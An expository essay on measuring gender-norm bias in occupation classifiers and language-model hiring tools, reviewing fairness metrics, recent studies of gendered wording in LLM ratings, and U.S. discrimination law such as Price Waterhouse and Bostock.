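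With only two groups, the generalised gap equals the ordinary difference between them multiplied by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one group's share of the population. A difference of 0.2 becomes 0.1 if the groups are equal in size, 0.05 if one group is 14.6% of the population, and 0.004 if it is 1%. This measure, too, gives very little weight to unfairness towards a small minority.

The generalised gap also compares only averages. If half of the women at one level score 0.3 and half score 0.9, while everyone at another level scores 0.6, the gap is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts half of the first group and all of the second. A zero gap is therefore necessary for demographic parity but not sufficient.

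### The norm-based measure as a form of equalised odds

Cheng and colleagues' $r_c$ fits into this scheme. They calculate it only for women who really have occupation $c$, so it tests one consequence of the requirement

$$P(R \le r \mid G = g,\ Y=1,\ A=\text{she}) = P(R \le r \mid Y=1,\ A=\text{she})$$

This requirement is equal opportunity, one half of equalised odds, applied within a single group with femininity as the protected attribute. It covers only women who have the occupation. The other half would require that the classifier mistake women for surgeons no more often when their biographies sound masculine. The same requirement for men would replace "she" with "he".

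If the requirement holds, $r_c$ is zero apart from chance variation, but $r_c$ can also be zero when the requirement fails, as the second classifier in the table shows. Calculating the generalised gap among the same women would detect that failure and measure the size of the differences in score. No published study appears to have done this for biographies.

An auditor has to check equalised odds both within groups and between them, because neither implies the other. In Cheng and colleagues' bag-of-words results, adversarial training had the lowest norm correlation of the methods they tried, at 0.41, but the largest gap in true positive rates between women and men, at 0.14.

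### The cost in data

Norm scores are continuous, so hardly any two women share one. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) note in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* that a dataset then has at most one person at each value, which makes it impossible to estimate an average there. The five surgeons, for example, have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.3. Treating each as her own group gives a generalised gap of 0.184. Randomly shuffling the scores among them gives the same gap, so it contains no information about femininity.

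Any usable estimate has to combine people with similar norm scores. The simplest way is to divide the scale into bins, but then a tiny change in a norm score can move someone into a different bin. Jiang and colleagues prefer a kernel estimate, in which a person with a norm score of 0.5 counts partly towards the averages at 0.4 and 0.6. They prove that with $N$ people its squared error shrinks as $N^{-4/5}$, compared with $N^{-2/3}$ for bins. Cutting the squared error to a tenth therefore takes about 18 times as much data with the kernel and about 32 times with bins.

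Noise also inflates the result, because the formula counts every deviation as positive. Grari and colleagues divide people into 50 equally large bins, which would leave about three of the 146 female surgeons in each. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bin averages will differ from the overall average by about 0.09 by chance. A perfectly fair classifier would therefore look nearly as unfair as the first one in the table. With 10,677 professors, the chance difference is about 0.01. An auditor can estimate this noise by shuffling the norm scores and repeating the calculation.

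Adding axes makes the groups much smaller still. Measuring masculinity and femininity separately would allow for biographies that are high on both, but ten bins per axis would give 100 cells for two axes, 1,000 for three and 10,000 for four. The 10,677 professors would then average about 107, 11 and one per cell.

Checking the axes one at a time requires less data but again allows gerrymandering. Suppose femininity and masculinity vary independently, and half of the women are high on each. A classifier that accepts only biographies high on exactly one of them accepts half of the women at every level of femininity and half at every level of masculinity, but it rejects everyone who is high on both.

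### Recent methods for graded attributes

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to get by with less data or to remove a graded attribute from the text's representation.

- *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) penalises differences between average predictions, and its method handles many continuous attributes at once. It aims at equal averages, so it does not guarantee equal distributions.
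- Kong and colleagues learn a representation whose whole distribution is nearly the same at every value of the attribute. If it is exactly the same, they prove, any classifier built on the representation has a generalised gap of zero. In their experiments, the method gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than existing ones.
- Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, adapt the repeated projections of Ravfogel and colleagues, using a regression on the graded attribute to find each direction. Their contribution is to make this work for kernel methods, which can capture non-linear patterns, and for several attributes together. It matched or beat other recent methods on their datasets.

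The last method would be easy to try on biographies. Cheng and colleagues' norm scorer is a linear model of averaged word embeddings, so a single projection that removes the direction of its weights would give every biography the same norm score. A different scorer might still detect gendered writing in the projected embeddings.

None of this work appears to have used a graded measure of gender in text. Kong and colleagues give age, income and weight as examples of continuous attributes but list gender as categorical. Two of the three datasets that Störck and colleagues used were inspired by American census surveys, in which researchers often record race as a percentage of a community's population. Good results on such data are weak evidence that the measures would work on norm scores, which are noisier than a person's age and depend on the choice of scorer.

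### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Individual fairness does away with groups. Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, which for scores means that two people's scores may differ by no more than the distance between them:

$$|R(x) - R(x')| \le d(x, x')$$

If two surgeons' biographies differ only in that one mentions a daughter, and the distance $d$ between them is zero, they must get the same score. This would rule out social norm bias directly. But somebody has to supply $d$, which means deciding for every pair of texts how much of the difference is relevant to the job. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics* cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that the rule of treating like cases alike is empty until people decide which similarities matter.

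Dentcheva and Tian describe a way to measure inequality between individuals without such a distance. An index from economics splits the inequality in people's outcomes into a part between groups and a part within them. In the example where the classifier finds 80 of 100 female surgeons and 80 of 100 male surgeons, all the inequality among surgeons is within the groups. But the index would be the same whether the 20 women the classifier missed were random or mostly had feminine-coded biographies, so it shows that some women do worse than others but not why.

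Under counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and others proposed in 2017, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's gender been different. Checking this requires a causal model of how gender affects everything else in the data. Cheng and colleagues agree that such a model would help account for social norms but object that one is rarely available.

For text, even with complete data, it is hard to decide what else should change when a person's gender is changed. A surgeon's biography might say that she attended a women's college, specialised in paediatrics and has two children. Changing "she" to "he" gives a biography of a man who attended a women's college, which is not what would have happened had she been a man. A more thorough change would replace the college, and perhaps also the specialism, since women may choose paediatrics more often because of what others expect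 of them. It might even change whether this person became a surgeon. As the model includes more consequences of gender, less remains of the biography that the classifier was meant to classify.

The complaint about gendered language raises the narrower question of whether a woman would get the same score if she described the same career in a more masculine way. Testing this requires only a second version of the text, which a person or a language model can write. However, it is difficult to change the style without changing the career described. For example, removing a mention of a woman's own children changes only the style, but removing a mention of the children she treats as patients removes evidence of her specialism.

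## How language models respond to gendered language

A researcher can test directly how a more masculine style affects a language model's ratings by putting two versions of a résumé into the same prompt and comparing the results. The association with gender norms that Cheng and colleagues measured may not carry over to language models, because it was found in classifiers trained on labelled biographies, and language models don't need such training to do the task. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models respond to gendered wording, although most of the models that rated candidates were small or already old.

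### What a name swap can detect

Most audits of language models in hiring keep the résumé fixed and change only the name or the stated gender. Let $R(l, s)$ be the rating that a model gives to a résumé with gender label $l$ and wording $s$. A name swap measures

$$R(\text{he}, s) - R(\text{she}, s)$$

for whatever wording the résumé happens to have. The complaint about gendered language concerns another quantity:

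$$R(\text{she}, \text{masculine}) - R(\text{she}, \text{feminine})$$

If a model gives a 7 to every résumé with masculine wording and a 6 to every résumé with feminine wording, whatever the name, swapping the names will not reveal any bias.

Studies that swap names also differ on which gender models favour. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier audits. In one, Jiafu An and others (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, and that interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. But Salinas and others (2024) found less favourable advice for names associated with women.

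Outside hiring, newer models can react very strongly to a stated gender. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* asked ten models how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that it is acceptable to torture or abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5's average agreement with torture was 5.44 when the victim was a man and 1.22 when the victim was a woman. Three of the ten models gave the same answer every time, whoever the victim was. Because models differ this much, an audit of one is a poor guide to how another will behave.

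### The wording of the advertisement

Some of the disagreement between name-swap studies may come from the job advertisements they use. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, by two researchers at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt described each candidate only as male or female and looking for work. The table gives the average ratings used to calculate the effect of agentic and communal postings.

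| Advertisement | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |

An auditor who used only the agentic advertisements would find a slight preference for men, and one who used only the communal advertisements would find a preference for women.

A significant difference for women (0.82) and a non-significant one for men (0.26) do not establish the paper's conclusion that agentic language penalises women in particular. The advertisements were also for different jobs, such as "Senior Sales Strategist" and "Patient Care Coordinator". Hiding the job titles left most of the effect in place (0.69 for women and 0.28 for men), but the descriptions were still of different kinds of work. The models may have been matching women to caring jobs instead of responding to the tone. When the same models played job seekers, women's interest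 in the two kinds of advertisement was almost equal, at 8.35 and 8.47.

The paper's abstract attributes the disparities mainly to the explicit demographic label, but the experiment behind this claim removed labels for race, not gender. It compared job seekers' interest in advertisements with inclusive language and in advertisements with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Interest in the second kind was 0.73 points lower when the prompt gave no race, 0.68 lower for white job seekers and 1.60 lower for Black job seekers. The experiment therefore does not show how much a gender label adds to the effect of wording.

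### Hedged answers in job interviews

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, varied the candidate's wording and never stated a gender. They collected 100 interview questions for software engineers and wrote a confident and a hedged answer to each. One confident answer begins "My greatest strength is problem-solving", and the hedged version begins "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving". In each simulated interview, a model scored the answers to ten random questions on a scale of 1 to 5, then decided whether the candidate should advance. Each of seven models ran 20 interviews with confident answers and 20 with hedged ones.

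Every model scored hedged answers lower than confident ones. On average, hedged answers scored 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, a drop of about 20%. The paper's abstract reports 25.6%, which is roughly the gap as a share of the lower score. The gap was smallest for a small DeepSeek model, at about 0.4 points, and largest for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, at 1.3. The paper gives two figures for Microsoft's Phi-4, 1.03 and 0.53, and only the second is consistent with the overall average.

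A score of 3 means "meets requirements". All seven models scored hedged answers below 3 on average, and six scored confident answers above 3. A gap of two thirds of a point can therefore decide whether a candidate advances.

Kharchenko and colleagues checked by hand that the two answers in each pair had the same content, but some of the pairs they print differ. When asked about managing several projects, the hedged candidate tries to prioritise by urgency and keep track of deadlines, while the confident candidate also uses task management tools. The extra detail may explain part of the gap.

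The link between hedging and gender is weaker than the paper suggests. It cites a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. In a 500-word answer, that is about eleven hedges for women and ten for men. A model that penalises hedging would therefore treat women and men almost equally on average, and most of the variation in the penalty would be between people of the same gender. Demographic parity and equalised odds could easily miss such a penalty. But the small difference between women and men also makes it harder to call the penalty gendered, unless hedging counts as feminine because people expect it of women.

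Models also penalise wording that has nothing to do with gender. When Kharchenko and colleagues removed words such as "the" and "a" from the answers, as some speakers of Slavic languages and Korean do, four of the seven models gave significantly different scores.

They then tried to reduce the penalty for hedging:

- An instruction to ignore hedging lowered the average gap from 0.67 to 0.60.
- Adding examples and asking the model to explain its scores lowered it to 0.52, although the gap grew for two of the models.
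- Fine-tuning, which trained the model to give both versions of an answer the same score, lowered it to 0.23.

The researchers could fine-tune only five of the models. Those five started with an average gap of 0.55, so fine-tuning reduced it by about 59%, not the 66% that the paper reports. This training applies individual fairness to pairs of texts that people have declared equivalent. Its objective has no term that rewards telling good answers from bad ones. A model could mostly satisfy it by giving every answer the same score, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that the model has become a fairer judge.

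### Which gender models infer from wording

If a model penalises feminine wording because of gender, it must associate the wording with gender. *Gender bias across LLMs* tested this with 20 pairs of phrases written as if by children, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" and the same sentence about a Superman action figure. Three pairs stated the writer's gender outright, as a check. The study prompted the same ten models to imagine a name, age and gender for the writer of each phrase, repeating this ten times.

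The paper codes "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and "non-binary" as 0.5, and measures how far the answers depart from the stereotype. The score ranges from 0, if the model always gave the stereotypical answer, to 1, if it always gave the opposite.

| Model | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
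| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

Every model mostly followed the stereotypes, including the three not in the table. Qwen3.6 attributed every masculine phrase to a boy but also attributed some feminine phrases to boys. Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, though Claude's result was no longer significant without the pairs that stated the gender. The other five models showed no significant difference between masculine and feminine phrases.

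The coding adds a "non-binary" category but scores it as the midpoint between "girl" and "boy". A model that always answers "non-binary" therefore gets 0.5, the same as one that answers "girl" half the time and "boy" the other half. The coding only partly addresses the complaint that there are too few categories, and it does not address the complaint that gender has more than one axis.

The GAPA dataset has separate human ratings for women, men and non-binary people. Wan and colleagues had 16 language models rate its physical descriptions and compared the results with the human ratings. The correlation ranged from 0.17 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models gave more ratings in the middle of the scale than people did. Most models agreed with people less on the ratings for men than on those for women or non-binary people.

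Some models avoided the question, for example by stating that non-binary people can have any eye shape and then either giving no rating or choosing the lowest one. These responses came almost entirely from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow instructions, and mostly concerned non-binary people. They are sensible given how strange the question is, but a researcher who recorded only the numbers would misread them as judgements that non-binary people are unlikely to have the attribute. A third category is therefore of limited use if models do not rate it.

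Both studies show that models associate wording with gender when asked to. Neither shows that this association affects how a model rates a candidate.

### Varying the label and the wording separately

To separate the effect of the name from the effect of the wording, Keita and colleagues used four versions of each résumé: a woman's name with feminine wording, a woman's name with masculine wording, and the same two wordings with a man's name.

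The main study used 2,484 résumés without names and created women's and men's versions of each for six racial and ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. But the men's versions also described the candidate in more masculine terms, so either the gender label or the wording could have caused the gap.

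The four-version experiment used four of the models and 300 of the résumés, drawn at random. The label was the name, a title such as "Mr" or "Ms", and the pronouns. The wording was an adjective at the start, a phrase about leadership and a sentence on what colleagues think of the candidate. Colleagues might call the candidate "caring, supportive, pleasant, and empathetic" in the feminine version and "assertive, decisive, analytical, and strong" in the masculine version.

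Keita and colleagues report the average effect of the wording, $D$, and the effect of a man's label with feminine wording, $N_f$, and with masculine wording, $N_m$. From these one can work out how much masculine wording raises the estimate for women and for men:

$$D_{\text{women}} = D - \frac{N_m - N_f}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{men}} = D + \frac{N_m - N_f}{2}$$

For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, $D$ is \$824, $N_f$ is −\$95 and $N_m$ is −\$563, so masculine wording is worth \$1,058 to women and \$590 to men. The table gives all the results to the nearest \$10. An asterisk marks label effects that are not statistically significant.

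| Model and role | Man's label instead of woman's | Masculine wording, women | Masculine wording, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | −330* | +1,060 | +590 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | +910 | +1,450 | +2,360 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary | +1,210 | +430 | +1,250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | +1,170 | +1,460 | +2,660 |
| GPT-4o-mini, expert | −150* | +1,030 | +1,330 |
| Mistral 7B, expert | +370* | +2,280 | +2,210 |
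| DeepSeek-V3, expert | +400* | +1,330 | +1,340 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, expert | +1,730 | +1,720 | +1,210 |

Masculine wording raised women's estimated salaries in all eight cases. Averaged across women and men, the effect of wording was statistically significant every time, ranging from 1.0% to 2.9% of salary. These effects are modest but close to the gap that people would notice in the main study, and the work history, education and skills were identical.

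GPT-4o-mini's estimates show what group fairness metrics can miss. An auditor who only swapped names and pronouns would find no significant difference between the estimates for women and men. But the estimate for the same woman is about \$1,000 lower when she is described in feminine rather than masculine terms.

Giving the models the role of a fairness-trained expert did not solve the problem either. The label had a significant effect in three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter role and in one in the expert role, while the wording had a significant effect in all four models in both roles. Some settings differed between the two sets of runs, so this comparison is only suggestive.

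In the experiment, masculine wording helped both women and men. This looks more like a general preference for masculine descriptions than a reward for conforming to the norms for one's own gender, which would have made feminine wording help women. The benefit differed significantly between women and men only for Mistral as an ordinary recruiter, where men gained more.

The main weakness is that the masculine and feminine phrases sometimes differed in content as well as wording. The masculine leadership phrases included "board committee chair" and "senior manager", and the feminine ones included "team lead" and "people manager". A board committee chair would normally earn more than a team lead, so part of the effect may reflect apparent seniority. A language model wrote the phrases, and nobody asked human readers how gendered they sound. The test also measured salary estimates rather than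 hiring decisions, and the four models are well behind the best available in late 2026.

A better test of the central claim would vary only wording that human raters consider both gendered and irrelevant to the job. It would also report results by occupation, because the average over 24 occupational categories reported here would hide a pattern like the one Cheng and colleagues found. It would need a larger sample too. With 300 résumés, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's label effect ran from −\$690 to +\$20, and halving its width would take about 1,200 résumés.

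### When the model writes the text

Recruiters and applicants also use language models to write about candidates, which can introduce differences in wording. Keita and colleagues had each model write a short recommendation for every version of the 300 résumés and counted the warm and the agentic adjectives.

The label alone made little difference. Only one of 16 comparisons was significant, and it went against the stereotype: GPT-4o-mini, as the expert, used a slightly smaller share of agentic adjectives for men. The wording of the résumé had a much larger effect. For Mistral, masculine wording lowered the share of warm adjectives by more than 5 percentage points in both roles. The effects of wording shrank considerably once the researchers removed the words they had inserted, which suggests that the models were mostly repeating gendered descriptions rather than inventing them. A recruiter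 who reads only the recommendation will still get a gendered picture of the candidate.

Models can also add subtler differences. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles. They paired each profile with 20 women's names and 20 men's names, for a total of 1,200 résumés per model. They deleted the names and contact details and replaced gendered job titles, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater". They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the remaining words whether the original name was a woman's or a man's.

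It could do so reliably for every family of models. The clues were the models' choices between neutral synonyms, which varied with the name, rather than overtly gendered words. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which a model describes women as caring and men as decisive. It also means a list of stereotyped words would probably miss the difference.

Every profile appeared under both women's and men's names, so real differences between women's and men's careers cannot explain the leftover information, as they could in Bias in Bios. A screening program trained on past decisions could learn to favour the terms that models tend to choose for men. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether any program does this. If one did, a woman could lose out because of wording that neither she nor the recruiter would recognise as feminine.

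## When favouring gendered language is unfair

Cheng and colleagues assume that a fair occupation classifier should show no association with gender norms, because careers should not depend on gender. This assumption rests on the moral premise that penalising people for conforming to gender norms, or for departing from them, is gender discrimination even when women and men fare equally overall. The premise is too broad if taken literally, because it would stop a classifier from using "computer" to recognise software engineers just because the word is slightly masculine.

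A narrower claim is easier to defend, namely that a penalty is unfair when the language is irrelevant to the job and counts against someone because of what people expect of women or men.

### Ann Hopkins's bid for partnership

The best-known legal precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins, a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, was a candidate for partnership in 1982. She had played a key role in winning a government contract worth about $25 million, and the trial judge found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record of winning major contracts. The firm put her candidacy on hold, and the partners in her office later refused to propose her again.

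One partner had described her as "macho", and another recommended "a course at charm school". The partner who explained the decision to her advised her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely". But the firm also had a legitimate concern, since even her supporters thought she was sometimes too harsh with staff.

Group fairness criteria would have been useless here. Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates. The firm admitted 47 of the 87 men, but one woman is too few to estimate a rate to compare with theirs. Her complaint was about the standard that partners applied to her, regardless of how women fared on average.

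Justice Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that an employer who acts on the belief that a woman cannot or must not be aggressive has acted on the basis of gender. If the job also requires aggressiveness, women lose out whether they are aggressive or not. Brennan added that stereotyped remarks do not automatically prove discrimination, because the employee must show that the employer relied on her gender. Similarly, an auditor who finds the word "mother" in a biography with a low surgeon score has proved little until a test shows that the word lowered the score.

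The precedent only partly fits the surgeon classifier, because partners penalised Hopkins for departing from feminine norms. A classifier that scores masculine writing higher penalises women for conforming to those norms, and it might well have favoured Hopkins.

### Equal outcomes for groups are no defence

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) deals more directly with equal outcomes. The Court ruled that firing someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. It gives the example of an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. This employer may treat women and men equally as groups, but has discriminated against both Hannah and Bob because of sex.

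The Court relied on two older decisions that also matter for classifiers:

- In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. It was no defence that the company favoured women overall.
- In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistic was accurate and the aim was equality between the groups, but an individual woman might pay more and still die as early as a man.

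*Manhart* suggests a legal problem for group-specific thresholds. If the threshold is 0.5 for women and 0.6 for men, a score of 0.55 gets a "yes" only if the person is a woman. Such thresholds may equalise the groups' true positive rates, but the rule depends on each person's sex.

The test in *Bostock* is whether the employer would have chosen differently if the employee's sex had been different. The answer depends on who is disadvantaged by gendered language.

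| Pattern | Women penalised | Men penalised | Would changing only the person's sex change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate norms for women and men | Masculine-coded | Feminine-coded | Yes |
| A penalty for women only | Feminine-coded | None | Yes |
| One masculine standard for everyone | Feminine-coded | Feminine-coded | No |

Hannah and Bob's employer follows the first pattern, and the company in *Phillips* resembles the second. A single classifier that receives biographies without names or pronouns is closest to the third, because it gives identical texts identical scores. Keita and colleagues' salary experiment also mostly fits the third, since masculine wording raised the estimates for both women and men.

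This matters for the objection that men with feminine-coded writing are also harmed. In the first pattern the objection fails, because harming Bob does not cancel the harm to Hannah. In the third it has some merit. The Court pointed out that Title VII does not apply when an employer fires a woman for lateness and would have fired a man for it too. By the same reasoning, disliking feminine writing regardless of the writer's sex may not count as intentional sex discrimination.

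One possible answer comes from the Court's example of an employer who hides applicants' sex but rejects anyone who ticks a box for "homosexual or transgender". The employer still discriminates, because the rule depends on sex. A screen designed to reject "feminine" writing might be unlawful for a similar reason. The argument is weaker against a company whose classifier learned the same preference from its training data, because this kind of claim requires intent.

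Title VII also restricts neutral tests that disproportionately exclude a protected group and are not needed for the job, a rule known as disparate impact. The rule depends on a difference between groups, so it offers little to a woman whose writing is feminine-coded when women and men fare equally. A classifier that applies one masculine standard but has equal rates for women and men could therefore violate neither rule.

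The law is also unsettled in late 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines meant to help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. Appel (2026), in *DOJ decision calls EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional*, reports that the Justice Department has called the commission's employment guidelines unconstitutional. Withdrawing the guidelines would not change Title VII.

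*Bostock* still applies to employment, but the U.S. Supreme Court has declined to extend it to sport. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the Court allowed schools to restrict girls' and women's teams to "biological females" and considered Title VII and *Bostock* irrelevant in that context.

### Why one masculine standard may still be unfair

American law supports the premise well when women and men face different standards, but the premise needs other support when everyone faces the same masculine standard.

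Part of the explanation comes from the psychologist Madeline Heilman's research on "lack of fit". As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, people associate women with attributes that seem not to fit jobs seen as male, and this perceived mismatch produces bias and holds back women's careers.

If bias works this way, it should affect some women more than others. A woman who seems more feminine will look like a worse fit for surgery than one who seems less feminine. Comparing averages for women and men can miss this difference.

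Lack of fit also suggests what is wrong with the shared standard. When most surgeons are men, a style common among men can come to seem part of being a surgeon. Applying that standard to everyone penalises people for lacking something the job never required. Men with feminine-coded writing have the same complaint, which is a reason to help them too rather than to dismiss the women's complaint.

However, Heilman's research is about people's expectations. A classifier that adds up word weights has no expectations about who will make a good surgeon, so similar results may have a different cause. The research is better evidence that such a classifier would add to an existing disadvantage than that it works like a biased employer. It also doesn't predict a penalty for every job, since feminine writing should seem to fit a job that people associate with women.

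### Can gender be separated from its consequences?

A more radical argument comes from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They reject the idea that sex is a trait that first exists on its own and then causes social differences. (They use "sex" for the social grouping that much of the literature calls gender.)

The main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. A causal model treats sex as influencing admission directly and through the choice of department. Researchers can hold the department fixed to isolate the direct effect. This assumes modularity, meaning that one causal path can change while the others stay the same.

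Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails because the choice of department is part of what sex means in society. In their phrase, "math is a male-y thing". They compare separating sex from department choice to estimating the effect of being Catholic separately from the Pope, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but Catholicism without any of these things would be a different religion.

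They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and possibly wrong, but it lacks the special moral weight of sex discrimination. It would gain that weight if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it.

Their view implies that the expectation that mothers will put family first is part of what it is to be a woman in our society. A classifier that penalises a surgeon for writing about her children in her biography therefore acts on gender, even if it would penalise a father equally. This covers the case that *Bostock* seems to leave out.

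But the two arguments are hard to combine, because the Court's test changes a person's sex and keeps everything else the same, which is the kind of operation Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise. The Court also assumed, for the sake of argument, that "sex" in Title VII refers only to biological distinctions.

Their view does not establish the moral premise by itself either. They accept that acting on sex is not always wrong and that a separate moral theory must settle when it is. They also leave open how to decide which features make up a social category. The neutral synonyms in Leininger and colleagues' generated résumés revealed the gender of the original name, but nobody would recognise them as feminine. Penalising these words among women looks more like the earlobe case than like penalising motherhood, yet a norm scorer treats both kinds of word alike.

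### Two surgeons, one with a family in her biography

Suppose two women have the same surgical training and record, and one ends her biography by mentioning that she is a mother of two. If that mention lowers her surgeon score so that a recruiter never sees her profile, she loses an opportunity for a reason unrelated to surgery.

An auditor should first check whether the extra sentence lowered the score only by diluting the surgical vocabulary. Biographies like these are short, so any sentence unrelated to surgery could have that effect. A fair comparison needs a version with an equally long sentence about something else, and a version about a father. The scores here are invented.

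| Last sentence | Woman's surgeon score | Man's surgeon score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Restores old clocks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mother or father of two | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Clocks lower either surgeon's score by 0.04. Being a mother lowers it by a further 0.08, while being a father lowers it by only a further 0.01. This resembles *Phillips*, where having young children counted only against women. If the father also scored 0.58, the legal case would be weaker, but both surgeons would still have lost points for something irrelevant to their work.

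Accuracy on average does not make the classifier's result fair to the surgeon whose score is wrong. A defender could reply that the classifier only predicts occupations, and that "mother" is evidence against being a surgeon if surgeons mention being mothers less often than other people do. That may be true, but so was the statistic about life expectancy in *Manhart*.

A better version of the reply is that every classifier relies on generalisations that are false of some people, and nobody objects to most of them. The objection to this generalisation depends on its connection with a disadvantage mothers already face at work, and on the stakes. A recruiter's search can affect somebody's career, while a tool for sorting old web pages probably will not.

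### The software engineer's "computer"

The norm scorer gives "computer" a weight of 0.124 in the masculine direction, so a classifier that uses the word will tend to favour masculine-coded biographies. But the word describes what software engineers work with, and it would still help to identify them if women and men wrote the same way. "Mother", by contrast, would probably lose much of its connection with surgery if people no longer expected surgeons to keep their families out of their biographies.

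This suggests a rough test for gendered words. A word that describes the work is fair to use, but one that is informative only because of who usually does the job, or how they are expected to present themselves, needs a better justification. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is not enough to distinguish the two. Computing is arguably as "male-y" as mathematics, so on their view a classifier that uses "computer" may also be acting on gender. Using the word is acceptable because it is relevant to the job.

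The objection that gendered words can carry information is therefore correct. It refutes the strongest form of the premise but not the narrower version.

Words such as "children" are difficult because they can both describe a job and signal gender. The automatic check for occupation-irrelevant words has to treat "children" as either wholly relevant to surgery or irrelevant. Two engineers may describe the same project differently, one as building a computer system and the other as helping hospitals plan their shifts. A classifier can reasonably be more confident that the first is an engineer. But if a recruiter treats that confidence as a measure of ability, the second engineer loses out because of how she described her work.

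Price Waterhouse's decision also mixed the partners' legitimate concern about Hopkins's treatment of staff with their stereotyped views about women. The Supreme Court held that, once an employee had shown that gender played a part, the employer could avoid liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. In 1991 Congress made the rule stricter for employers, allowing employees to win if they showed that sex was a "motivating factor".

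An auditor can use the Court's approach by keeping the words that describe the work, neutralising the rest of the gendered language, and checking whether the decision changes.

### The captain of a women's chess team

Suppose an applicant for a management job captained a women's chess team. The captaincy is some evidence of leadership. The word "women's" adds little about her ability to manage people, but it reveals her gender. If deleting the word raises her score, the classifier is probably penalising her for being a woman.

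Her writing need not be feminine. Chess may count as masculine, so a single scale from masculine to feminine could put her biography in the middle. The clue to her gender is not a stereotype, and neither are the women's colleges that the norm scorer picks up. A man who captained a team may write only "chess team", so his biography has no matching gendered word for a classifier to penalise.

Group fairness criteria could easily miss the problem because such words are rare. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of qualified women in general but rejects everyone whose text mentions a women's team, and that 2% of qualified women mention one. The overall rate for women is then

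$$0.98 \times 80\% = 78.4\%$$

If the rate for men is 80%, the gap is only 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 qualified women in the test, the margin of error on their rate alone would be about 2.5 points.

Deleting "women's" can remove relevant information. If the applicant founded the team because the existing club made women unwelcome, the word is part of the achievement. It would also be relevant if she were applying to run a programme for girls. It is usually better to stop the classifier from penalising the word than to remove it from what people read.

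### "She could have written it differently"

Some people will object that writing style is a choice, unlike sex or race, and that employers judge people's choices all the time. An applicant who knows that family details lower her score can leave them out.

Hopkins could have worn make-up and jewellery, as the partner advised, but that did not make the demand acceptable. In a clearer example from *Bostock*, an employer fires women who support the Yankees and keeps men who do. Supporting a baseball team is a choice and has no legal protection, yet the firing is still sex discrimination. So even if someone chose a trait, that does not excuse penalising it only in women.

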